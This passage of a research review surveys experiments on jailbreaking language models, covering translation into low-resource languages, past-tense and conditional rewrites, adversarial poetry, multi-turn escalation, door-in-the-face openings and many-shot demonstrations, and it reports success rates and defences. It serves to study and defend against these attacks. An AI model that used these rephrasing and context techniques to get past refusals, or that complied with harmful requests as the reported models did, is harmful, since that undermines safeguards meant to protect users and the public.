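These models' replies looked safer in Lao largely because the models were less competent in it. The same weakness probably inflates the fall in refusals that Aziz and colleagues report, since their models are of similar size and both studies include Llama-3.1-8B. It can't explain the whole fall, because Aziz and colleagues could still use measurements of the models' internals to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones in the low-resource languages, though the signal was weaker.

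The larger open models and the commercial ones could state the aim of 60.1% to 94.7% of the low-resource requests, depending on the group and language. Their harmful replies became more common even though they usually understood what the user wanted. This is consistent with the models recognizing harmful requests but failing to refuse them, though misunderstanding may still explain some of the harmful replies in the languages where their scores were lowest.

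A further experiment by Nawal and colleagues largely removes that doubt. They kept the request in English, translated the page, and told the model to answer either in English or in the page's language. Among requests for which the four commercial models fetched the page under both instructions, harmful replies rose from 50.3% to 57.4% when the answer had to be in the page's language. The increase was 12.3 points in Chinese and Hindi but only 1.4 points in Igbo and Swahili, where it could be due to chance. The request was the same English text both times, so its language can't have hidden the harm. Of the requests that got a harmful reply only in the page's language, 52% had been refused in English. If models learn to refuse partly by learning set phrases, as the formulaic openings of many refusals suggest, they may refuse less reliably in languages where they were trained less on those phrases.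 Mismatched generalisation could then involve the form of the reply as well as the form of the request.

Native speakers checked the harmfulness labels only in English, Chinese and Hindi. The rates of harmful replies in the other four languages come from automated judges, but measuring the fetching rates does not require a judge.

### Tense and mood

Safety training can fail when a harmful request in English is reworded in a different tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had a model rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 57% of the rewritten ones on a single attempt and 88% at least once in 20 attempts. When the requests were rewritten as questions about the future, it complied with 61% at least once in 20 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compliance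 rate rose from 0% for direct requests to 53% for questions about the past, but only to 5% for questions about the future.

These rewrites changed both tense and sentence type, because most of the originals were commands and the new versions were past-tense questions. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the two changes by putting 100 requests into eight grammatical forms. Under greedy decoding, Gemma 2 2B complied with none of the commands, 11 of the present-tense questions, 17 of the past-tense questions and 24 of the conditional sentences, the most of any form. Changing commands to questions therefore had a larger effect than changing the questions from present to past tense.

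The pattern holds across 16 other open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. With ten attempts per request, the conditional form was the worst for every model, raising the share of requests that succeeded at least once by 15 (Tulu 3 70B) to 71 percentage points (Apertus 8B). Larger models weren't reliably less vulnerable, and the effect grew with size in three of the eight model families.

Klerings and colleagues also tested a possible cause, the phrasing of training prompts. Commands make up between 59% and 87% of the user prompts in the public post-training data they examined. They fine-tuned three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the model before any post-training. All three copies were trained on similar general data, but one had no safety examples, one had safety examples phrased only as commands, and one had safety examples in mixed forms. The table gives the percentage of harmful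 requests that succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Noun in place of the verb | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Present-tense question | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Past-tense question | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Future-tense question | 76 | 40 | 11 |
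| Passive question | 76 | 49 | 13 |

This result strongly supports mismatched generalisation, because the researchers controlled what the safety training covered. Safety examples phrased as commands taught the model to refuse harmful commands but barely affected its responses to conditionals. Mixed examples taught it to refuse conditionals too, but it then complied with more commands, perhaps because fewer of the safety examples were commands. However, the experiment used one small model with light training, and commercial developers use far more safety data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a different side effect when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense requests. With refusals making up 5% of the training mix, the attack's success rate over 20 attempts fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of harmless borderline requests rose from 3% to 22%.

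These grammatical forms seem unlikely to hide the harm, since the dangerous words are still there in ordinary English, and Klerings and colleagues' probes detected harmfulness about equally well in every form. Gemma 2 2B also refused fewer harmless requests on alarming topics when they were phrased as conditionals (8 of 100) than as commands (25 of 100). So the form appears to influence refusal separately from the harm.

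Reasoning summaries from OpenAI's 2024 o1 models give more direct evidence of why models answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that when an attack succeeded, the summary showed that the model had recognised the request might be harmful, and the model then often answered because the question was historical. This suggests that it judged the historical question to be less dangerous. Sometimes it was right, as the o1 models often gave general information on, for example, how to write an article when the original request had asked for the article itself. A change of grammar can therefore change what the user is asking for, so some of the measured compliance may be with a milder request.

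### Verse and emotional tone

Verse changes much more than grammar. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, had a model turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a public benchmark into poems and put both versions to 25 models, once each. Average compliance rose from 8.1% to 43.1%, with large differences between models:

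| Model (2025) | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.9% | 55.4% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 62% comes from 20 handwritten poems with no prose versions for comparison, so the larger set is the better evidence. Even in that set, verse may not be what caused the effect. The rewriting model imitated poems that the team had composed to get past refusals, which used metaphor and a narrative frame. The experiment had no prose rewrites by the same model as a control, so it can't separate the effect of verse from that of metaphor or of rewriting in general.

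Metaphor, unlike a change of tense, could plausibly hide the harm in a request. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models refuse more often because they can't interpret the request in a poem. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5 nano complied less than GPT-5 (1.5% against 6.1%), but the smaller of OpenAI's two open models complied more than the larger one (23.3% against 8.9%), and Qwen3-32B complied more than Qwen3-Max. A comprehension test like the one Nawal and colleagues used would help test this explanation. If a model can identify what a poem requests and still supplies it, the verse hasn't hidden much of the request from the model.

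GPT-5 and the Claude models can presumably interpret verse at least as well as the models that did badly, so a general inability to extend refusal to poetry can't explain the failures. The developers of GPT-5 and Claude may have trained these models on stylised requests, or on something broader that also covers verse.

Emotional tone seems to have a smaller effect on compliance than reported. Panda and Rai (2025), in *Say It Differently*, rewrote requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, polite and threatening, and tested 16 models, most of them open models from 2024. On 200 HarmBench requests, compliance rose from 9.0% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 14.0% to 28.5% for Grok 4. But these rates appear to count a request as a success if any of the eleven tones worked, which gives each request eleven chances when rewritten and only one in its original form.

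The results for single tones look very different. Averaged over all 16 models, the original requests succeeded 10.4% of the time, while the success rates for individual tones ranged from 2.3% (passive-aggressive) to 13.8% (curious). Only the curious, fearful and compassionate tones succeeded more often than the original requests. If the two sets of figures are comparable, most emotional tones made these models refuse more often, and much of the apparent effect came from the extra attempts.

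### Instructions and explanations

Jordan deliberately changed the requested content, which the experiments described so far try to keep fixed. Jordan tested six models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two judge models sorted the "movable" requests, which a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered, by what a full answer would provide. Those asking for a procedure, script, template or analysis of weaknesses counted as requests for usable content. For 265 of these cases, Jordan had a rewritten version that asked for an explanation of the same topic, and sampled four replies to each rewrite from the model that had refused the original.

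In 263 of the 265 cases, the model never refused the rewritten request. One of the two exceptions was a block by the provider's classifier. The count falls to 257 if cases with any disagreement between the judges are also excluded.

Some of the original requests would also have received four answers in a row by luck. Jordan estimated how many from their earlier refusals. If a model refused $r$ of $n$ earlier replies, and every refusal rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it answers the next four times is

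$$\prod_{j=0}^{3}\frac{1+n-r+j}{2+n+j}.$$

For a request refused twice in five replies, this probability is $\frac{4\cdot5\cdot6\cdot7}{7\cdot8\cdot9\cdot10}$, or one in six. The probabilities for all 265 cases sum to about 29, so chance explains very little of the result.

This mostly looks like a correct distinction rather than a failure to refuse. An explanation of how a fraud works generally helps a criminal less than a finished script does, and it has many more honest uses. Many of the original prompts also probably didn't warrant a refusal, since they came from sets of benign and controversial prompts rather than the most harmful group, and the models had already answered them some of the time.

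The explanations would be a failure if they contained the usable content that the model had withheld. Jordan's judges compared each reply with the rewritten request, so a reply scored as full compliance with a harmless question may or may not have also satisfied the original request. Scoring the same replies against the original requests would show whether they did. The result also does not show how models would respond to requests for explanations of the most dangerous topics, where even an explanation may be harmful.

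The experiment also lacked a paraphrase that changed the wording but still asked for usable content. It needed one because turning a command into a question can lower refusal by itself, as it did in Klerings and colleagues' models. But in a separate test by Jordan, which used 88 pairs of rewritten prompts that differed only in who would benefit, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the versions that helped others and 76.5% of the self-serving ones. Rewording alone doesn't remove most refusals, at least for that model, so the kind of answer requested is the most likely explanation for a change as complete as the one Jordan found.

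### Differences between subjects

Models also refuse requests on some subjects far more readily than on others. In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) wrote 20 scenarios for each of seven areas of wrongdoing, and two prompts for each scenario. One prompt asked the model to identify and analyse the harm, and the other asked for help committing it. Five open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B, DeepSeek R1 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Nemo 12B) answered each prompt three times, giving 4,200 replies.

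A judge model scored harmful guidance from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as compliance. The last column of the table gives the share of model-and-scenario pairs in which the model scored at least 4 for identifying the harm when asked to analyse it, and complied when asked to help.

| Subject | Compliance | Compliance if the cut-off is 4 | Identified the harm, then assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
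| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 3.3% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 0.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 5.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 21.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 56.7% | 79% |

The same model can behave very differently depending on the subject of the request. Llama 3.3 complied with 52% of requests about surveillance but none about environmental crime. Overall, subject accounted for 36% of the variation in scores and the choice of model for 15%.

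Subject and wording varied together, though. Bugaud notes that prompts about surveillance and scientific fraud more often presented the task as an engineering problem from someone in authority, while those about trafficking and corruption tended to name the crime. The subjects also differ in how clearly the acts are illegal. Within labour abuses, models complied with none of the requests about exploiting migrants and 84.4% of those about monitoring workers, which is legal in many settings. Differences in how harmful the requests are may therefore justify some of the 71-point range between subjects. Gemma 3, which judged the responses, was also one of the models tested, and no person checked its scores.

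The last column of the table seems to show how often models recognised a harm and then assisted with it, but much of its rise from 4% to 79% follows from higher compliance, since a pair can count only if the model assisted. A rough comparison of the columns suggests that models had identified the harm in about nine in ten of the cases where they assisted with surveillance, but in only about a quarter of those where they assisted with trafficking. Compliance on trafficking was highest for scenarios about supply chains, where the harm may be harder to see, so models may have assisted in some of those cases because they failed to recognise it.

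Stronger commercial models mostly identified the harm and refused. Bugaud tested five of them on the same scenarios through GitHub Copilot, a coding product with its own instructions and filters. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Scientific fraud and surveillance again had the highest averages, at 16.4% and 9.4%. GPT-5.2 had the highest single rate, 40.4% on scientific fraud, but content filters rejected some of its prompts, so it was tested on fewer scenarios.

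Bugaud's analytical prompts told the model that there was a harm to find, which makes the harm easier to recognize than it would be in a request for help. These prompts also ran in separate conversations from the requests for help, so the replies cannot show whether the model noticed the harm while designing a surveillance system and carried on, or thought about it only when asked. The comprehension test by Nawal and colleagues has the same limitation, because it also ran separately from the replies. Asking the model afterwards in the same conversation would not solve this, because its own answer would then be part of the context. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence from when the model processes the harmful request, either its written reasoning, which may be incomplete, or its internal activity.

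## Experiments on earlier turns of the conversation

Experiments on earlier turns can keep the final message identical and change only what comes before it. They test the common belief that chat models become less likely to refuse harmful requests as a conversation gets longer. Length itself might have this effect, or the cause might be something that often happens in long conversations, such as the model agreeing to a small request before it receives a larger one.

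### Reported rises with the number of turns

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 4,053 conversations of three to ten turns, in English and Chinese. A judge model scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 10. The scores fluctuated over the first three turns and fell markedly after the fourth, especially on ethics and aggression.

That pattern comes from only one of the benchmark's seven attack types, the one that relies on false arguments. Human writers also steered each conversation towards harm as it went on, so the fifth message probably asks for something worse than the second. They ended conversations at different points, so the scores for late turns come only from the longer ones. The scores could have fallen in the same way if the models judged each message separately and later messages were more harmful.

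Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *MultiBreak* that multi-turn jailbreaks succeed more often than single-message ones, and that the gap grows with the number of turns. Their benchmark contains 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. For each conversation length, they used a different model to write single-message jailbreaks with the same harmful aims, and compared the success rates.

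However, Song and colleagues grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak needed, which selects on the outcome. A conversation is in the six-turn group because six turns worked, so the grouping itself raises that group's success rate. If shorter conversations had failed for the same aims, those aims are also harder than average, which lowers the success rate of the single messages. Both would widen the gap between the conversations and the single messages even if extra turns had no effect.

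*MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests, warns about a similar problem with the average number of turns before a model first complies. This average leaves out every run in which the model never complied. With one escalation method, it was 5.8 turns for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 6.9 for GPT-4o, but that doesn't mean Claude gives in sooner. With another method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't fully comply with any of 200 harmful goals, so it had no average.

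*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) counts a conversation as a success at a given turn if the model has produced an unsafe reply at or before that turn, so the success rate can only stay level or rise as conversations continue. Averaged over four models from 2024, the rate in English rose from 21% after one turn to 36% after five, but it grew by only about two percentage points between the fourth turn and the fifth. Among the roughly two-thirds of conversations with no unsafe reply by the fourth turn, about 3% had their first on the fifth, compared with 21% of all conversations on the first turn.

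As with repeated single prompts, the conversations that remain are mostly the ones in which it is hardest to get models to comply. The rise from 21% to 36% could therefore occur even if length had no effect on refusal.

### Three explanations and what they predict

The simplest explanation for the advantage of a conversation over a single message is that each turn gives the model another chance to comply, so successes accumulate even if the probability on each turn never changes. If this is the whole explanation, the same number of separate single-message attempts should succeed about as often, and the advantage should disappear when researchers score only the reply to the last message.

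A user may also spread a harmful request over several messages, none of which looks harmful by itself. Singhania and colleagues suspect that safety training consists mostly of short English conversations. If so, failing to refuse such a request would be a form of mismatched generalisation. On this explanation, if the last message states the harmful request in full, the model should respond the same way with or without the earlier turns.

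The third explanation is that the model stays consistent with its own earlier replies, which remain in the context. A text that begins helpfully usually continues helpfully, so compliance should rise after the model has answered a similar request and fall after it has refused one. Merging the user's messages into one prompt should remove the effect, because that prompt would contain none of the model's replies.

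### How far extra attempts go

Yang, Lee and colleagues argued in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) that multi-turn jailbreaks yield largely the same gains as retrying single prompts. Zhang and colleagues, who compared five multi-turn methods, also warned that a higher success rate may reflect "simply a larger search budget".

Retrying can produce gains of this size. Song and colleagues ran five sets of multi-turn jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B up to ten times without changing the scripts. With Llama Guard as judge, ten tries instead of one raised success rates by 17.5 to 28.7 percentage points. The rate for the RedQueen set rose from 7.0% to 33.6%. A multi-turn method that starts again after a refusal would get similar gains from retrying, in addition to any effect of the conversation itself.

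Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, tested a multi-turn method with and without the conversation history. The method succeeded on 94% of the requests to Llama-3-8B with the history, and on roughly 70% when the model received each message without the earlier ones. Most of the successes therefore didn't need the history, but it added about 25 points, which extra attempts can't explain. Compliance also fell when they shuffled or shortened the history and kept the final request the same.

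*M2S* (2025) merged multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts. Many models complied with the merged prompts at least as often as with the original conversations. This counts against consistency as a general explanation, because a merged prompt contains no earlier replies from the model. It also counts against the idea that jailbreaks work only by spreading the harmful intent across turns, since a merged prompt presents everything at once. For these jailbreaks, what the user wrote seems to have mattered more than the number of turns.

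### The last message with and without its history

A more direct test is to send the same last message twice, once after the earlier turns and once alone. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, ran this test on 1,000 five-turn conversations about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. The conversations begin with background questions and end with a harmful request. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

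| Model | Illegal activities, last message alone | Illegal activities, with history | Offensive content, last message alone | Offensive content, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 33.5 | 88.0 | 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5 | 28.9 | 43.9 | 78.8 | 84.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6 | 24.1 | 78.8 | 68.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8 | 14.4 | 71.2 | 80.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
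| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The conversation history raised compliance with requests about illegal activities by 12 to 33 percentage points for four of the five OpenAI models. Compliance rose by almost the same number of points for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, but the odds ratios are about 71 and 4, respectively, because GPT-4o mini almost never complied without the history, while GPT-4o already complied with more than a quarter of the requests.

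These gains may come from the model staying consistent with its answers to several earlier questions on the subject. The earlier questions may also make the reason given in the last message more believable. Extra attempts don't explain the gains well, because most of the earlier messages ask harmless questions. Spreading the intent over several turns doesn't explain them either, because the last message states the request in full. The experiment didn't include a conversation of the same length about something else, which would have helped to separate these possibilities.

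On offensive content, the OpenAI models complied with 71% to 88% of the last messages without the earlier turns. Adding those turns raised compliance for three of the models and lowered it for two. The last messages evidently worked as jailbreaks by themselves, so they are a poor baseline for measuring how much earlier turns increase compliance with a direct request.

Each set of conversations also follows a single template, which Kumarappan and Mujoo chose because it worked well in preliminary tests. Although the conversations cover many topics, they therefore don't show that other kinds of conversation would have the same effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that a safety system could check the last message again without the earlier turns. In their data, this might have stopped many of GPT-4o mini's failures on illegal activities, but few of the failures on offensive content.

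### A refused larger request

Jordan's experiment, run in August 2026, used better controls. It adapted the door-in-the-face persuasion technique, in which someone makes a large request, is turned down, and then makes a smaller one. In a 1975 field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request.

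Each of Jordan's 60 final requests asks for an opinion about real institutions, such as which major UK funeral provider is least honest with bereaved families. One opening is a larger version of the same request, which asks the model to rank all the institutions, call the ranking objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagrees. The other openings are a harmless factual question about the same kind of institution and a larger request on an unrelated topic. The model's reply to the opening stays in the context for the final request.

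Nine models gave ten replies to each request in each condition. The table shows compliance in per cent and changes from the direct request in percentage points. The last column comes from a separate comparison with its own direct requests.

| Model | Direct request | After a harmless question | After the larger request | Change after the larger request (95% interval) | Change after an unrelated larger request |
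|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 (28.2 to 45.0) | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 (4.8 to 22.7) | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 (17.2 to 35.0) | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 (8.2 to 25.7) | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 (−25.3 to −6.8) | −30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 (−22.7 to −8.3) | −23.8 |
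| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 (−1.8 to 12.5) | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 (−31.5 to −15.2) | −25.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 (−6.0 to 1.7) | −11.8 |

The larger request raised compliance on four Claude models and lowered it on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with similar shares of the direct requests, so different baseline rates don't explain why compliance rose by 36.5 points on Opus 5 and fell by 23.0 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gain for Opus 5 is larger than the 33.3-point gain in the 1975 experiment, though its odds ratio is slightly smaller (4.6 against 5.0).

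Conversation length alone can't explain these results, because all three kinds of opening add one turn. The harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points, and seven of the drops were statistically significant. On every model, compliance was 0.7 to 22.8 points higher when the larger, refused request was on a related subject than when it was on an unrelated one. On Haiku 4.5, this difference was about 12 points, but the unrelated request had lowered compliance by more than 30 points, so the related request still lowered it overall.

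#### Openings that the model partly answered

Both judges called Opus 5's reply to the larger request a full refusal in only 57.5% of the conversations. In those, it complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time, compared with about 97% in the others. Of 15 opening replies that Jordan checked by hand, four had already ranked every advertising agency, which left the model little reason to refuse to name the worst one.

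The partial answers account for only some of the gain. When each request is compared with its own direct baseline, the gain after a full refusal is 27.0 or 33.7 points, depending on how the requests are weighted. The raw difference between 42.3% and the 29.3% for direct requests is only 13 points, but it understates the gain because Opus 5 was more likely to refuse the opening fully when the smaller request was also difficult. These figures are less certain than the main result because Jordan did not assign which openings the model refused.

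#### Requests from public benchmarks

All 60 requests ask for opinions, and many people would say that a model should answer them, so the gains don't show that the technique would work on dangerous requests. Jordan also tested six models on their own "movable" requests from public benchmarks, and none gained significantly. The estimate for Opus 5 was −13.3 points, but with 30 requests and one reply per condition, the interval runs from −33.3 to +6.7.

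Jordan proposes that a model tends to keep to the position it took in its previous reply, so whether a follow-up request succeeds depends on how much the refusal covered. When models refused the opinion requests, they mostly said that they would be guessing. A follow-up that asks for one pick, openly labelled as an opinion, avoids that objection. Most of the benchmark requests that models refused ask for something usable, such as instructions or code. A refusal to write harmful instructions also covers a shorter version of them, so asking for less doesn't help.

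This would explain why the kind of request matters, but not why Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5 responded so differently to the same opinion requests. It is also unclear whether an opinion request is enough to produce a gain. Across 39 benchmark cases with a request for an opinion or explanation, the average change was +6.4 points, with an interval from −4.6 to +17.7. Jordan also considered whether the tactic backfires because models notice it, as people sometimes do, but none of the 5,400 final replies after a larger request mentioned a tactic.

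### Why another answered request raised compliance

The harmless questions lowered compliance, but the largest increase in Meincke and colleagues' persuasion study came from the commitment prompts, in which the model had first answered an easier request. The two studies share three models, so the choice of models can't explain the opposite results. The table compares the changes in percentage points. Its last column is calculated by subtraction from Jordan's published differences.

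| Model | Easier request, then a regulated substance | Harmless question, then an opinion | Harmless question, then a benchmark request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +33.1 | −34.5 | +5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +59.9 | −10.5 | −2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.9 | −29.5 | 0.0 |

The choice of control doesn't explain the opposite signs either. In both studies the baseline appears to be the final request by itself.

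The kind of final request probably explains part of the difference. The harmless question had little effect when the final requests came from a benchmark and usually asked for usable content, as Meincke and colleagues' requests did. This could explain why there was no drop, but not why there were rises of 16 to 60 points.

The rest may depend on how closely the two requests are related. The harmless question in Jordan's study is on the same topic as the final request, but its answer is a fact instead of a judgement. The easier request in Meincke and colleagues' study is for the same kind of help as the harder one, so the model's answer sets a precedent. Consistency with earlier replies would then raise compliance in their study. It might lower compliance in Jordan's, if a neutral factual answer makes a blunt opinion afterwards seem out of place, though nobody has tested this.

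Other differences between the studies could affect the size of the gap. Jordan reports that Meincke and colleagues scripted the earlier compliance, so the model had no opportunity to refuse the easier request. They also counted partial answers as compliance, which Jordan did not. A direct test would use the same opinion requests and requests for usable content after each opening, either a harmless factual question or an easier version of the final request.

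### Whether an early refusal lasts

If models stay consistent with their own replies, an early refusal should make later ones more likely. In Singhania and colleagues' tests, 54.7% of all conversations led to an unsafe reply within five turns, compared with 6.64% of those in which the model refused the first message. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 40.6% and 8.2%.

These differences are only observational. Models are more likely to refuse the first message on some topics, and they would probably refuse later messages on those topics too, whatever they had said before. A conversation that starts with a refusal also has only four chances left, instead of five, to produce an unsafe reply.

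Differences between topics alone can produce a large gap between all conversations and those that start with a safe reply. Suppose models give unsafe replies on 90% of turns for half of all topics and on 1% of turns for the other half, and no turn affects any other. Over five turns, 52% of all conversations would contain an unsafe reply, but only 13% of those with a safe first reply would contain one.

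Asif, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, found that models differ greatly in how well their refusals last. They tested models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, in interactions that averaged 14.7 turns. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 failed later in the interaction after at most 10% of their first refusals, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Haiku's overall rate of prohibited actions was also much higher, at 41%, compared with 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4% for Opus, so the difference in how well refusals last may simply reflect how often each model fails in general.

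Experiments that add a refusal to the context give better evidence. Jordan cites a 2023 study by Zeming Wei and colleagues in which artificial examples of refusals made jailbreaks less successful. Li and colleagues inserted a refusal at different points in a conversation and kept the final request the same. Compliance fell wherever they put the refusal, and it fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening.

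Jordan's benchmark tests support the same conclusion, using refusals the models wrote themselves. When the conversation opened with a different request that the model had previously refused, compliance with the final request fell by 5.5 to 27.8 points on the five models with at least 30 requests. A harmless opening question changed compliance by −2.8 to +5.3 points, so having an earlier turn doesn't by itself explain the drop.

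The effect might still come from the user's first message rather than the model's refusal, since someone who has just asked for something harmful may seem less trustworthy. Researchers could test this by keeping that message fixed and following it with a refusal in some conversations and a neutral answer in others. Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 would be worth including, because an unrelated refused request made both more likely to answer the opinion questions, which wouldn't be expected if they were simply staying consistent with an earlier refusal.

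## Experiments on demonstrations and context length

In most of the conversations described so far, the model wrote its own earlier turns, but researchers can also write both sides. An invented exchange in which a user makes a request and an assistant answers it is called a demonstration, and a long context can hold hundreds of them. Many demonstrations might weaken refusal because the model learns to comply from examples of compliance, or because a long context weakens refusal whatever it contains.

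### From five demonstrations to 256

According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models at the start of 2023 could process about 4,000 tokens at once, the length of a long essay, and by April 2024 some could process a million. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used the longer context to place up to 256 harmful demonstrations before a harmful request. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, but 256 consistently produced harmful replies. On requests about violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods, the share of harmful replies was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens.

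Demonstrations that didn't match the topic of the final request still worked if they were varied. When the request concerned deception, demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones, but demonstrations about discrimination alone failed.

Anil and colleagues described the trend with a formula. For $n$ demonstrations,

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n)\right]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K.$$

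$C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls, and $K$ is a floor. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a power law. It differs from the law for repeated attempts because $n$ counts examples within a single prompt.

The same kind of curve fitted harmless tasks such as trivia questions. This suggests the effect comes from in-context learning, the general ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from harmful demonstrations, which is consistent with this explanation.

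### What a log-probability can show

The left side of the formula is a negative log-probability. To calculate it, researchers take a harmful answer written in advance, find the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer, take the logarithm and reverse the sign. They then average over many requests. A lower value means the model has become more likely to give the prewritten answers.

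For a yes-or-no question, a value of 2.3 means a probability of about 10%, and 0.1 means about 90%. The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its value is the sum of the tokens' negative log-probabilities.

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.5. The negative log-probabilities sum to about 139, so the probability of that exact answer is around $10^{-60}$, even if the model always complies but words its answers differently. If demonstrations raise each token's probability to 0.55, the sum falls to about 120. That could happen merely because the model has picked up the style of the written answers.

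The measure, like the probabilities of a reply's first tokens, can show changes too small to appear in yes-or-no labels, but it can't replace a success rate. In Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, the measure fell steadily for Llama-3.1-8B as the number of demonstrations grew, while the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. Anil and colleagues also sampled and scored replies from Claude 2.0, so the contrast between five and 256 demonstrations for that model doesn't depend on log-probabilities.

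### Attempts to stop the effect

The formula also shows why some remedies only postpone the problem. Suppose $K$ is zero and a model starts to comply once the negative log-probability falls to some threshold $T^*$. The number of demonstrations needed is

$$n^*=\left(\frac{C}{T^*}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

If training doubles $C$ and leaves $\alpha$ at 0.5, an attack needs four times as many demonstrations, but it still succeeds if the context is long enough. Anil and colleagues found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the starting level, $C$, but barely changed the slope, $\alpha$, even when the training data included prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations.

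Changing the prompt worked better. With 205 demonstrations and requests about deception, adding a warning before and after the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54%. Anil and colleagues did not measure how much the warning would reduce the model's usefulness on ordinary requests.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did flatten the slope on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, which mixed ordinary conversations with prompts where a proper reply followed many bad demonstrations. They also tested input sanitisation, which removes the special tokens that mark turns when they appear in the user's text, so that invented exchanges no longer look like real ones. The table gives the percentage of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate after the largest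 number of demonstrations (28 for the third set of harmful questions, 48 for the others).

| Test set | Original model | Sanitisation only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insulting the user | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Fine-tuning did not make the model refuse more harmless requests. In long ordinary conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's replies.

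On the first set of questions, some slope remained after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would return at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They did not test this because they took the model's limit to be 8,192 tokens, but Kim and colleagues ran the same model at about 128,000 tokens. It is still unknown whether the remedy lasts in long contexts, but a longer test could settle this.

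### Length against content

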